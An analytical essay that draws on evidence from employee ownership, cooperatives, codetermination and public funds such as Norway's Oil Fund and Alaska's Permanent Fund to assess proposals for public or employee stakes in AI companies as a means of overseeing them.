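Birkhead (2024), in *Keeping them honest?*, found a similar correlation among large and mid-sized US companies from 2008 to 2019. Managers manipulated earnings less at firms that gave shares to most of their staff. Birkhead suggests that employee owners watch each other and receive more financial information, so managers find it harder to invent figures. Employees also have less to gain from false accounts. In earlier studies, the average employee's holding was about $27,000 and the average manager's about $2.2 million. If false accounts raised the share price by 10%,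 the manager would gain $220,000 and the employee $2,700. An employee who held the shares through an employee stock ownership plan usually could not collect that gain until leaving the firm.

That reasoning is less reassuring about AI companies, because an engineer with $5 million of listed stock has more to gain from a false report than Birkhead's average manager and can sell much sooner than a member of an ESOP.

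#### Who is watching whom

Adwan and his colleagues offer a different explanation, which does not require employees to oversee anyone. Managers sometimes understate profits so staff will not ask for more pay, or overstate them so staff will not leave. Employees who own shares push less hard for wages and are less likely to quit, so managers have less reason to mislead them. As this explanation predicts, Adwan and his colleagues found a stronger effect in countries where more workers belonged to unions and in industries where staff had more rival employers to choose from.

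Francesco Bova found something similar for disclosure in a study of 279 US listed companies with varying amounts of employee ownership. According to NCEO's *Corporate Disclosure by Publicly Traded ESOP Companies*, employee ownership went with more and better disclosure at unionised firms but had no measurable link with it at the others. This is a correlation, and firms with share plans may differ in other ways.

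If the gain comes from calmer wage bargaining, giving shares to the general public would not reproduce it, because citizens don't negotiate their pay with OpenAI. Giving shares to AI companies' employees might not help much either, because few of the engineers belong to a union.

The more recent work tends to support the idea that employees monitor managers. *Employee Stock Ownership Plans and Market Stability* (2025) uses 10,777 yearly records of Chinese listed firms from 2014 to 2022 to study share-price crashes, which often happen when managers can no longer hide bad news. Its main measure of crash risk rises when a firm's weekly returns include a few very large falls. After firms adopted a share plan, this measure was lower by about three-tenths of its usual spread across firms. The researchers compared firms with their own past and with similar firms that had no plan, which gives better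 evidence than a simple correlation, but the firms still chose whether to adopt a plan.

The effect was stronger where other large shareholders could credibly threaten to sell, which suggests that staff and big investors oversee managers better together. Earlier studies had found no effect, or the opposite effect, where executives took most of the plan's shares or the firm disclosed little.

Staff may also deter fraud without owning shares. *Curbing Corporate Fraud From Within* (2026) reports that firms with better-educated ordinary employees commit less fraud, partly because such employees are better at noticing it. AI companies employ some of the best-educated workers in the world. If education explains much of the monitoring, those companies already benefit from it, and protecting employees who speak up might improve monitoring more than granting them more shares.

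### Why small plans often beat large ones

Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found that the size of employees' stake in a company was a poor guide to how well they oversee it. They studied productivity, pay and shareholder returns at US companies that set up employee stock ownership plans. At firms with a moderate number of employees, plans holding less than 5% of the shares left both workers and shareholders better off. The gain was weaker at firms with very many employees.

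Free riding explains the second finding. Suppose employees own 4% of a company in equal shares, and one of them stops a manager from wasting $1 million. She gains $200 if the company has 200 employees but only $2 if it has 20,000, and in the larger company she probably doesn't know the manager.

Larger employee ownership plans raised productivity in some firms, but their average effect was small. Kim and Ouimet attribute the small average to companies' motives for creating the plans, such as saving cash on wages or fending off a takeover. Faleye and his colleagues studied firms with employee stakes of at least 5%, so these motives may partly explain why those firms grew slowly.

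A voluntary public stake in AI could have the same problem. If a company gives the government 5% of its shares in the hope of friendlier regulation, the shares serve a defensive purpose, like an ESOP that managers set up against a raider.

Employee-owned firms have a good survival record overall. Fidan Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse followed US listed companies from 1999 to 2011 and found that those with employee ownership laid off fewer people in the two recessions and were less likely to disappear. This too is a correlation, since a firm with safe prospects may find it easier to persuade staff to hold its stock. Some employee-owned firms have also failed spectacularly.

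### The Co-operative Group

The Co-operative Group is the UK's largest consumer cooperative. In 2013 it had 90,000 employees and ran food shops, pharmacies, funeral homes, farms and the Co-operative Bank. The bank's shortage of capital nearly caused the rest of the Group to collapse, and the Group lost £2.5 billion that year. Its board had already asked Paul Myners, a former fund manager and government minister, to investigate how it was governed.

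The members were formally in charge of the Group. According to *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (Myners, 2014), it had 8.1 million members, who elected 48 area committees with about 600 people in total. The area committees elected seven regional boards and chose 15 of the Group's 21 directors. Ordinary members could vote only for their area committee and could not attend the Group's general meetings.

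A new member needed at least five years to reach the Group's board, because each level required one or two years' service at the level below. Directors also had to keep their seats at all three levels, so some faced re-election every year. This left about 35 people eligible for the 15 seats. In 2012 and 2013, three of the ten regional seats up for election had only one candidate. Members had designed these rules partly to keep out raiders who might join the cooperative to break it up.

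#### What the directors could not do

Most of the 15 directors had no experience of running a large business. The rules required a yearly audit of the board's skills, but Myners was told that nobody had ever completed one. When the board discussed an advertising campaign meant to change how customers saw the food shops, a director interrupted to ask whether a loaf of bread would cost the same in every store. Several directors wanted shorter summaries of complicated financial matters, and some admitted relying on fellow directors who were accountants.

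Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, rose through these elections to become the Group's deputy chair, and he also chaired the bank from 2010 to 2013. He had worked in a bank only briefly, as a young man. When a parliamentary committee questioned him in November 2013, he said the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it actually had £47 billion. The financial regulator had approved his appointment, so members were not the only people who failed to check his suitability.

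A separate review by Sir Christopher Kelly found that the bank had barely examined the property loans of the Britannia building society before merging with it in 2009. Kelly concluded that the makeup of the Group's board, and the small pool its members came from, "made a serious governance failure almost inevitable". The same board later supported an attempt to buy more than 600 branches from Lloyds, but the deal fell through in April 2013.

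Directors complained that executives had kept information from them. Both reviewers rejected this as an excuse, because directors have a duty to ask. But people also told Myners that earlier managers had discouraged challenge, and the Group's rules barred executives from the board. Information therefore reached the directors mainly through the managers they were meant to check, and few directors could tell when something was missing.

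The elections gave directors another reason not to press hard on unpopular subjects. Regional boards treated them as delegates, told them how to vote and could remove them. One person at the Group said it was hard to take bad news back to the regions before an election. Members also wanted different things, as Hansmann's theory would predict. One director listed colleagues' aims as a dividend, low prices, doing social good and free-range chickens.

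#### Ownership or board design?

Myners relied on interviews and the Group's own documents and did not carry out a forensic investigation. He was a severe critic, and some members accused him of wanting to turn the cooperative into an ordinary company. His evidence about the board is still hard to explain away, and it suggests that the board's design was a bigger problem than customer ownership.

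Nationwide, which its customers also own, had a similar turnout and stayed in good financial health over the same period. A nominations committee had selected people with senior experience for its board. At the Group, 8.5% of the members who received a ballot paper voted in 2013, and a higher turnout would not have changed who was eligible to stand.

Shareholders did no better at some rival banks. Members owned Halifax until it joined the stock market in 1997, and the economist John Kay served on its board before and after the change. In *The Co-op's mistake was to detach responsibility from power*, Kay writes that he felt little more accountable to shareholders than to members, since "effective accountability was really to my colleagues and my conscience". Halifax later merged with Bank of Scotland to form HBOS, which needed a rescue in 2008. A parliamentary commission found that HBOS's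 non-executive directors, many of them successful in other industries, had lacked the banking expertise to see the main risks.

Customer ownership did make the Group's failure slower to come to light and harder to repair. No investor could sell the Group's shares or buy control of it, and few analysts followed it. The Group also could not issue ordinary shares to replace what it had lost, which Myners reports was more than half of its net assets in five years.

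He proposed a smaller board with an independent chair, six or seven experienced outsiders and two executives. He refused to reserve any board seats for lay members, comparing the idea to making Manchester United field three players from Rochdale. A council of about 50 elected members would question the board and guard the cooperative's principles. All members would vote on the directors every year and approve large transactions.

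The elected representatives, who had the most to lose from the plan, controlled whether it passed. Changes to the rules needed two-thirds of the votes, and three or four regions voting as blocks could stop them. The Co-operative Group (2014) put four principles of reform to a general meeting in May, and the delegates backed them. In August they approved a new structure with an expert majority on the board, direct votes for members, and a council of 100. They also kept three board seats for directors whom members nominate. The elected representatives gave up their power only after a loss that might have closed the business.

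### United Airlines and Fagor

In 1994, United Airlines' pilots, machinists and salaried staff took 55% of the company in exchange for about $4.9 billion in cuts to their pay and benefits over several years. The airline's directors had plenty of experience, and employees chose only three of the twelve. But employees could veto some major decisions, and their unions had a large say in who ran the airline. In 1998 the unions opposed the president's promotion to chief executive, and he left. In 2001 they demanded that the chief executive go, and the board replaced him.

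United's employees were less successful at settling disputes among themselves. The flight attendants never joined the plan. The pilots had accepted lower pay in return for stock, and by 2000 they wanted the pay back. They refused overtime that summer, United cancelled thousands of flights, and the pilots won pay rises of more than 20%. The airline then lost $2.1 billion in 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, after the government refused to guarantee a loan.

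The industry's troubles explain most of this. Air travel fell sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which hijackers seized two of United's planes. US Airways went bankrupt a few months before United did, and Delta, Northwest and American all followed within a decade. Employee ownership probably left United weaker when the shock came, because employees' stakes were too small and too hard to sell to make up for lower wages, not because employees failed to remove managers.

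Fagor Electrodomésticos, a maker of kitchen appliances, was the successor to Ulgor, the first Mondragon cooperative. In 2005 it borrowed heavily to buy Brandt, a French rival. Spain's housing market crashed a few years later, which reduced demand for kitchen appliances, and Asian manufacturers were selling at lower prices. Fagor lost money for five years and built up debts of about €850 million, though its worker-owners accepted pay cuts of more than 20%.

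The other Mondragon cooperatives had helped Fagor before, but in October 2013 they refused to lend it another €170 million, and the company, which had around 5,600 workers, collapsed. Many of its members moved to jobs elsewhere in the group, but they lost the capital in their accounts.

Here too the industry and the timing matter most, followed by the debt from Brandt. An Algerian conglomerate then bought Brandt, but conventional ownership did not save it, and a French court liquidated the business in December 2025. Worker ownership may still have delayed the closure of unprofitable lines, since the people voting would have lost their jobs. The other cooperatives decided to stop. They had a lot of money at stake, and their members did not work there.

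### Votes without shares

Codetermination gives workers a vote without requiring them to own shares, so it helps show what the vote alone can do. In a large German company, an executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints the executives, oversees them and can dismiss them. Shareholders and workers each elect part of the supervisory board.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021) report in *What Does Codetermination Do?* that workers in Germany fill a third of supervisory board seats at firms with 500 to 2,000 employees and half at larger firms, where the shareholders' side has the deciding vote in a tie. Only in coal, iron and steel do workers have half the seats without that tie-break. Most other European countries with codetermination laws give workers between 20% and 40% of the seats.

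The table compares the German reform described earlier with similar tests in Finland and Norway, where the law also covered only some firms.

| Country | What researchers compared | Effect on wages | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Small stock companies formed just before and just after the 1994 reform | 1.0% higher, but anywhere from 1.9% lower to 3.9% higher is plausible | More capital; no fall in profits detected |
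| Finland | Firms above and below 150 employees, before and after workers gained the right to seats in 1991 | 1.6% higher, but anywhere from 0.2% lower to 3.4% higher is plausible | Fewer workers pushed out of work; productivity and survival up, if anything |
| Norway | Firms just above and just below the size at which workers gain the right to seats | None detected | Not the focus of the study |

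NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) reports that German firms with worker directors had 40% to 50% more long-term capital. That is a surprisingly large difference when workers hold a third of the seats, and in a later NBER overview Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer describe capital intensity only as "if anything, slightly higher". Firms do not seem to keep their workforce just below the size at which the law requires worker directors, as they would if worker directors cost them a lot.

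A simple comparison of Norwegian firms with and without worker directors can mislead. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Christine Blandhol and three co-authors followed workers who changed jobs between 2004 and 2014. Those who moved to a firm with worker directors gained about 4% in pay, relative to colleagues who moved between firms without them. When a firm's output fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.9% at firms without worker directors and by 0.2% at firms with them.

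Firms with worker directors paid more, but they were also larger and more unionised, and such firms pay more anyway. The wage advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for size and union membership. The share of firms with worker directors jumped at the legal threshold, but wages did not. Most studies of employee ownership and fraud have no similar threshold that could be used to test their findings.

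#### Why the effects are small

Jäger and colleagues give three explanations. Worker directors are nearly always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European firms already consult their staff informally, so a formal board seat adds less. Strong labour law and industry-wide union bargaining may also already deal with the problems that worker directors would otherwise take up.

The last explanation has some evidence against it. If industry bargaining hid the effect, it should appear where industry agreements cover fewer firms. A Cato Institute brief on the German study reports that the effect was no larger there, or where works councils, the elected bodies that deal with daily working conditions, are more common. Worker directors also made little difference in France after 2015, although relations between unions and employers are much more hostile there than in Germany.

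The minority explanation is harder to test, because few companies give workers a true half of the votes. Studies of German firms where workers hold half or nearly half of the board seats have found moderate effects on wages, but in opposite directions. One found that workers accepted slightly lower pay in return for protection from layoffs. This would be a sensible use of power by people whose main asset is a job, and it would not show up in average wages.

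Blandhol and her co-authors conclude that workers would not gain from a law giving them seats on company boards. Jäger and Schoefer are more hopeful that better-designed representation could help, and point to Finland, where firms and workers negotiate its form. Workers there often receive information but have little power to block decisions, and this arrangement was associated with higher productivity. The disagreement is partly about the goal, since codetermination will disappoint someone who wants higher wages, but a minority of seats might satisfy someone who wants an outsider present when executives explain themselves.

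None of these studies measures that second benefit well. Scandals have occurred at companies with and without worker directors. Worker directors held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board during its emissions fraud. Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing, had no worker directors.

### What the better overseers had

These cases suggest that spreading ownership does little by itself to improve oversight, and that four other conditions matter more. Directors need to understand the business and get some of their information from sources other than the managers. Somebody must be able to dismiss the managers, and at least one owner must have enough at stake to use that power.

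The Co-operative Group's directors could dismiss its executives but lacked the knowledge to judge them. At HBOS, eminent directors with the wrong expertise failed in much the same way. An AI company's board would therefore need people who can read a safety evaluation and notice what the testers left out, which a career in retail or politics would not teach them to do.

United's employees had information and the power to remove a chief executive, and used both. They also had a large stake, but each group of workers used its influence partly to raise its own pay. At Mondragon, the other cooperatives had a large stake in Fagor and no jobs there to protect, which made it easier for them to refuse it more money. This, like the Chinese evidence on share-price crashes, supports having a few substantial owners alongside many small ones. But large owners are not always good ones, since an investor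 with 5% of an AI company would watch for waste and self-dealing but might still want an early release.

The Senate bill would meet some of these conditions, since its commission would have a lot at stake and could put directors on the boards. But the commission might be unable to replace a board that resisted it, and the bill reserves only one of the seven seats for AI expertise, which is probably too few. A passive 5% stake with no votes would meet only the condition of having a lot of money involved.

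Choosing experts creates another problem, because somebody has to decide who counts as one. Myners wanted a committee to screen candidates before members voted, and REI's board used a roughly similar process to keep two union-backed candidates off its ballot. As safeguards, Myners proposed giving the elected council up to two of the committee's five seats and letting members propose their own qualified candidates in some circumstances, but existing directors would still have held the majority. A public fund for AI shares could go further by giving the screening to people whom neither the companies nor the sitting commissioners had picked. It could also publish the criteria, so that rejected candidates could at least find out why.

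## What public funds do with their shares and dividends

Supporters of public voting shares say a fund can steer companies. Critics say a dividend turns citizens into defenders of the companies that pay it. Norway has the largest public fund in the world, and Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982, so both claims can be tested against a fairly long record.

### How Norway's fund votes

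Norway puts the state's income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund. The fund is worth $2.3 trillion and owns shares in roughly 7,200 companies, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*. That is about $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, but Norwegians don't receive direct payments from the fund. The government spends part of the fund's expected return through the ordinary budget. In 2022 these transfers paid for about a fifth of the budget, according to the Norwegian government's *Report on long term perspectives for the Government Pension Fund Global*.

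Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, manages the fund. Parliament and the finance ministry set the aims, but the bank exercises the ownership rights independently of the ministry, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), so no minister tells the managers how to vote at Alphabet. Their main instruction is to earn the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. The ministry also limits them to 10% of any company's voting shares, so the fund cannot take control of a company. The fund in the Senate bill would start with half of each company it covers.

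Norges Bank Investment Management announces each vote five days before the meeting and gives a reason when it opposes the board, according to its *Vår stemmegivning*. This practice is unusually open, but the manager seldom opposes the board. In 2025 it followed the board's recommendation on 94% of resolutions.

The workload partly explains this. The fund votes on about 110,000 resolutions a year, and spending an hour on each would take about 60 full-time staff. The managers therefore rely on written guidelines that they can apply to thousands of companies. A fund that owned only AI companies would vote at perhaps a few dozen meetings a year and could study each resolution properly.

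### Its votes on AI in 2026

The fund voted on several AI proposals at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting. The table shows its votes, from Norges Bank Investment Management, alongside results from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The last column is an estimate that excludes the ten-vote shares, which mostly belong to the founders, and assumes that their holders all voted with the board.

| Proposal at Alphabet | Fund's vote | Support | Estimated support without the ten-vote shares |
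|---|---|---|---|
| Report on customer data privacy | For | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| One vote for every share | For | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | Against | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on water use and AI | Against | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Report on climate goals and AI's energy demand | Against | 7.3% | 22.6% |

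The privacy proposal mainly concerned governments that buy Google's AI and cloud services. Nolan (2026) reports in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that more than 40 investors wanted Alphabet to explain how weak oversight could let its products help with surveillance, censorship or the choice of targets. They cited the company's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Alphabet replied that its safeguards and disclosures were already adequate.

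The founders' extra votes would have defeated the proposal anyway, but more than four-fifths of the other votes were also against it, as the last column shows. The Next Web writes that other large investors often follow the Norwegian fund's lead, but if so, few of them did here. Only the proposal for equal votes, which was about the shareholders' own power, would have passed without the ten-vote shares.

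The fund opposed writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter because it saw no significant gaps in how Alphabet managed the risk. Alphabet had set up a separate committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, but it met only once that year.

The fund owns 1.2% of Meta's shares but has 0.5% of the votes. In May it backed five of the ten shareholder proposals, including one calling for an assessment of how Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbots. All ten failed. The chatbot proposal won about 27% of the vote, the best result so far for an AI proposal at a large US company, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). At Amazon the fund voted with the board on every item.

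ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* reports that Norway's fund backed every shareholder proposal at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces. One proposal, for a human rights assessment, won 56% of the votes not held by insiders, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). It failed because Palantir's founders control nearly half of all the votes.

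Microsoft has no shares with extra votes, so it is a better place to look for the fund's influence. In 2025, shareholders proposed a report on whether the company's human rights checks were working, after news that the Israeli military had used its products for mass surveillance. The fund, which held 1.35% of the company, voted against the proposal, according to Skjeseth (2025) in *Norway*. It did support a separate proposal for a report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems. The proposal it opposed got more than 26% of the vote, so the fund's support would not have changed the result. Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote on a similar proposal on December 8, 2026.

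The only AI proposals that the fund supported at these companies were requests for information. Under its guidelines, it opposes shareholder proposals that would "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods", which would probably include a resolution to delay a dangerous model. Norway's managers have therefore chosen to rule out much of what Bernie Sanders hopes a public fund would do.

### Whether it has changed any company

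Selling shares seems to have worked at least once. In 2005 Norway's finance ministry excluded Kerr-McGee, a US oil company, from the country's oil fund because it was exploring off the coast of Western Sahara under a licence from Morocco, which occupies most of the territory. Kerr-McGee let the licence lapse in 2006, and the ministry allowed the fund to buy its shares again. But other investors had also sold, and campaigners were pressing the company to leave, so the fund's sale was at most part of the reason it left.

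The fund may also have some influence just by saying what it wants. In 2012 it published a note on how it expected boards to behave, and Ruth Aguilera and three co-authors later found that companies in its portfolio moved towards those expectations. This resembles the earlier finding that companies cut emissions when environmentally minded pension funds held more of their stock. But reforming a board costs a company far less than giving up a profitable product.

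The failures are easier to find. In September 2026 the fund supported a proposal for Nike to give more detail on how it would meet its climate targets, but Nike's shareholders rejected it (Kaye, 2026, *Nike shareholders reject climate proposal backed by Norway wealth fund*). A more serious failure came in August 2025, when the fund excluded Caterpillar because Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. Caterpillar announced no change in its sales, and within three months Norway had suspended the rules that led to the exclusion.

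### When the ethics rules reached the technology companies

Under those rules, an independent Council on Ethics looked for companies that made banned products, such as nuclear weapons and tobacco, or contributed to serious wrongs, such as human rights abuses. It then recommended what to do about each company. Norges Bank's board made the final decision and could exclude a company, put it under observation or use its position as a shareholder to try to change it, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*. The bank usually published its exclusions and its reasons.

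In the summer of 2025, many Norwegians were angry that the fund owned shares in companies tied to Israel's war in Gaza. The fund quickly sold several Israeli holdings. Citizens can evidently influence such a fund through politics and the press, even though they have no vote in it. But their pressure changed which companies the fund owned much more than it changed how those companies behaved.

The US State Department disapproved of the Caterpillar decision. A bigger problem lay ahead because the Council on Ethics was investigating several technology companies. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, pointed to a UN expert's report that named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. The fund's six biggest shareholdings were large technology companies and made up about 10% of its value. Stoltenberg argued that a fund that had to sell the world's largest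 companies could hardly remain a global index fund.

On November 4, 2025, Norway's parliament stopped new exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the Council on Ethics could still tell the bank about companies that broke the rules, and the bank could still talk to those companies, vote against their boards or sell their shares for financial reasons. However, the Council's findings are no longer public, according to its own *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. The public therefore became less able to check the fund just when the rules might have affected its largest holdings.

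The committee reported on October 15, 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises its proposals. The bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed. The Council would stay independent but would no longer recommend what action to take. The reasons for exclusions would be public again. The fund could also invest in nuclear weapons makers from allied countries that are recognised nuclear powers.

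*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens, the Socialist Left and the youth wing of Stoltenberg's own Labour Party immediately attacked the nuclear proposal, while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it. The Labour government needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, so parliament could still reject the proposal. Reuters reported earlier that year that central bank governor Ida Wolden Bache saw a widening gap between what Norwegians and foreigners expect of the fund.

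These events offer some support for the fear that public owners protect the companies they own. A fund with a tenth of its money in large technology companies was reluctant to apply its ethics rules to them. A fund with all of its money in AI companies would have a much stronger reason to hesitate, and its government would answer to the voters who received the dividends. Still, Norway's government did not propose more lenient laws for the companies. It feared losing a large part of an ordinary global investment and having trouble with the United States. A US fund would not face the second pressure.

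### Oil income and Norway's climate policy

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite Norway's oil stakes as proof that public owners go easy on harmful industries, but they give no evidence for the link. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is an unlikely source of evidence because it invests only abroad, so it owns no shares in Equinor, the country's largest oil producer. The state owns 67% of Equinor directly, holds its own interests in many oil fields and taxes oil profits at 78%.

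If anything, the fund has done the opposite. In 2017 Norges Bank advised the government to drop oil and gas companies from the index that the fund follows, because Norway already depended heavily on the price of oil. Two years later the government agreed to sell the fund's shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil, but to keep those in large companies such as Shell and BP. Norges Bank's advice was about financial risk and had little to do with the climate.

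There is reasonable evidence that oil income in general has held Norway back from limiting oil production. The government still grants new exploration licences, and in 2020 it gave oil companies a temporary tax break that encouraged a wave of new projects. Burning the oil and gas that Norway exports causes roughly ten times as much carbon pollution as the country emits at home. Denmark, which earns far less from oil, stopped offering new licences in 2020.

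However, Norway introduced a carbon tax in 1991, one of the first in the world, and applied it to offshore oil platforms. More than nine in ten new cars sold there in 2025 were electric. Norway's domestic emissions have fallen by only about an eighth since 1990, compared with more than a third in the European Union, but Norway already got nearly all its electricity from hydropower, so it had no coal plants to close.

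Taxes, jobs and the state's direct stakes have probably made Norway slower to limit drilling, while the fund's small holdings in foreign companies probably made little difference. Norway's dependence on oil money has come mainly from sources that a government can have without a public fund. A US government that relied on taxes from AI companies could be similarly tempted to delay limits on them.

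### Why Alaska pays a dividend

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and the legislature spent the money within a few years. That led voters in 1976 to amend the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties and lease payments into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its capital.

Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, expected politicians to spend those earnings on favoured projects unless residents had a personal reason to object, which a dividend would give them. He hoped recipients would defend the fund against anyone who tried to raid it. His first plan paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court rejected it in 1982, and the state then paid every eligible resident, including children, the same $1,000.

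For more than three decades, the dividend followed a formula that paid out roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years. Politicians knew that residents noticed the cheque every autumn.

#### The 1999 vote and the 2016 cut

The first serious test came in September 1999, after the price of oil had fallen to about $10 a barrel and left a hole in the budget. The state asked voters whether to use part of the fund's earnings for public services, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. The vote was only advisory, but 83% said no, and the legislature left the earnings alone for years afterwards. Many voters evidently did not trust the promise that dividends would come first, and the plan would have made future dividends smaller.

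Oil prices fell sharply again in 2014. By 2016 Alaska had a deficit of billions of dollars, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, but in 2017 the state Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs an annual appropriation like any other spending, and that a governor can veto it.

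Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in October 2018. His lieutenant governor had resigned in a scandal a few days earlier, and Walker was trailing in a three-way race, so the dividend cuts were not the only cause. The winner, Mike Dunleavy, promised to pay the full dividend and make up for the earlier cuts, but he could not persuade the legislature to do it. In 2018 legislators had begun taking about 5% of the fund's average value each year to split between dividends and public services, so a larger dividend now leaves less for schools and hospitals.

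The 2025 dividend was $1,000, although the old formula, still in law, would have paid about $3,800. The 2026 payment of $1,200 is also well below what the formula would pay. The recipients Hammond relied on to protect the earnings kept politicians from using them for 34 years, but could not do so once the state ran short of money.

Some voters who defended the cheque were also asking the state to spend the savings that future cheques depend on, which was slightly different from what he had in mind. Paying the full amount set by the formula as well as the rest of the budget would have meant taking more than 5% a year from the fund, which could shrink it over time.

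Alaskans appear willing to pay a tax to keep their dividend. In 2017, a telephone survey for the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, asked about 1,000 Alaskan voters to choose between ending the dividend and introducing a state income tax. Roughly two-thirds preferred the tax. In a 1984 survey, about 70% had preferred to end the dividend. The 2017 survey was done for a group that favours such payments, and it is easier to support a tax in a survey than at the polls, but the shift over three decades is large.

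#### Whether Alaskans defend the oil companies

Protecting the dividend did not require anyone to oversee the oil companies. The Permanent Fund holds shares, bonds and property around the world and takes no special control of the firms that drill in Alaska. The state has power over those firms because it owns the land, taxes the oil and regulates the industry. Receiving a dividend gives Alaskans no extra say over pipelines.

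The clearest example came in March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Prince William Sound. Alaskans had received dividends for seven years by then, and the payments had not prompted them to check whether the industry was ready for a spill. But the payments did not make them defend Exxon afterwards. Alaskans helped to win a citizens' council, later recognised in federal law, with members from fishing groups, towns and Native communities along the coast. The companies that run the pipeline terminal pay for the council, but it picks its own experts and publishes criticism of those companies. It owns no shares in them and works through a law and a contract. It is probably the best model in Alaska for people who want the public to oversee AI companies.

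Votes on oil taxes have been more mixed. In 2007 the legislature raised these taxes, and in 2008 it used some of the windfall to add $1,200 to a dividend of $2,069. But in 2014 about 53% of voters chose to keep a later tax cut for the industry, and in 2020 about 58% rejected a tax increase on the largest oil fields.

Those two results probably reflect how many Alaskans work in the oil industry or depend on it, and the campaign against the 2020 measure, which outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The idea that people with a dividend side with the industry explains the results less well, because the fund's investments pay for the dividend and oil production taxes go mostly to the ordinary budget. Higher taxes on oil companies would have left more of the fund's money for dividends, as supporters of the 2020 measure argued, so a voter who cared only about the cheque should have voted for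 the increase.

Nobody appears to have isolated the dividend's effect on Alaskans' views of oil companies. The state has paid it to everyone since 1982, so there is no obvious comparison group. Alaskans probably became strongly loyal to the dividend because they received it, but there is little evidence that this loyalty extended to the companies.

That is less reassuring for AI, because Alaska's cheque has long come from investments separate from the local oil industry. Under the Senate bill, the cheque would come from the profits of the companies that the public was supposed to be restraining. If 83% of voters defended that cheque, many would also be defending the companies.

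### Canada keeps ministers at a distance

Canada chose a different way to protect a public fund from politicians. CPP Investments manages more than C$700 billion for the Canada Pension Plan, which collects compulsory contributions from workers and employers. The federal finance minister consults the provinces and appoints the fund's directors from candidates selected for their expertise through an independent process. The Hoover Institution notes that the board chooses the managers, decides how to invest and sets pay, and that the fund's assets are legally separate from the government's. The federal government needs the agreement of most provinces to change these rules.

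This design makes it hard for a minister to order the fund to rescue a factory in a marginal constituency, but it also makes it hard for contributors to influence the fund. The law requires CPP Investments to seek the highest return without undue risk of loss, and members do not vote for its directors or on its policies. The fund must hold public meetings in the provinces every two years, but it does not have to act on what people say there.

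In May 2025 CPP Investments, which manages the Canada Pension Plan's money, dropped its promise to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Contributors who objected could not vote anyone out. Several young Canadians later sued, arguing that the fund was mishandling the risks that climate change poses to their pensions. A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to disagree with a fund manager, and a court may decide only whether the managers were careful with the money.

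An AI fund built like this would be much safer from a president who wanted to control what chatbots say. But its managers would have no instruction to weigh public safety against profit, and citizens would have no way to give them one. Parliament could write a safety goal into the law, as the Senate bill does, and leave independent managers to apply it, but those unelected managers would then be making a political judgement.

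### What happens when AI shares fall

Norway's fund invests in thousands of companies, as well as bonds and property, and Canada's is similarly broad. A fund that received half the shares of a few dozen AI companies would depend on a single industry, and the difference would matter most when that industry had a bad year.

Suppose three funds each hold $20,000 for every citizen and pay out 5% a year, or $1,000 a person. The first holds only AI companies. The second has 10% in AI companies and 60% in other shares, with the 10% similar to the share Norway's fund had in large technology companies. The third, a rough stand-in for Canada's, has 5% in AI companies and 50% in other shares. The last two hold the rest in assets whose value does not change. Norway and Canada don't pay citizens this way, but the same arithmetic applies to what they can spend on budgets and pensions.

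| Fund | Pay-out before the fall | AI shares fall 30% | AI shares fall 30% and other shares fall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies only | $1,000 | $700 | $700 |
| Spread like Norway's | $1,000 | $970 | $910 |
| Spread like Canada's | $1,000 | $985 | $935 |

A family of four would lose $1,200 a year from the AI fund and between $60 and $360 from the others. The last column is there because a crash in AI shares would probably also pull down shares in chip makers, energy suppliers and banks, so even a broad fund would lose value.

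A fund can make its payments decline more gradually by basing them on its average value over several years, as Alaska does. If the AI fund used a five-year average, the first payment after the fall in share prices would be $940, and payments would then drop by $60 a year to $700 unless prices recovered. But a fund needs extra cash to pay out more than it receives from its companies, and the Senate bill would not let the AI fund sell shares to raise it.

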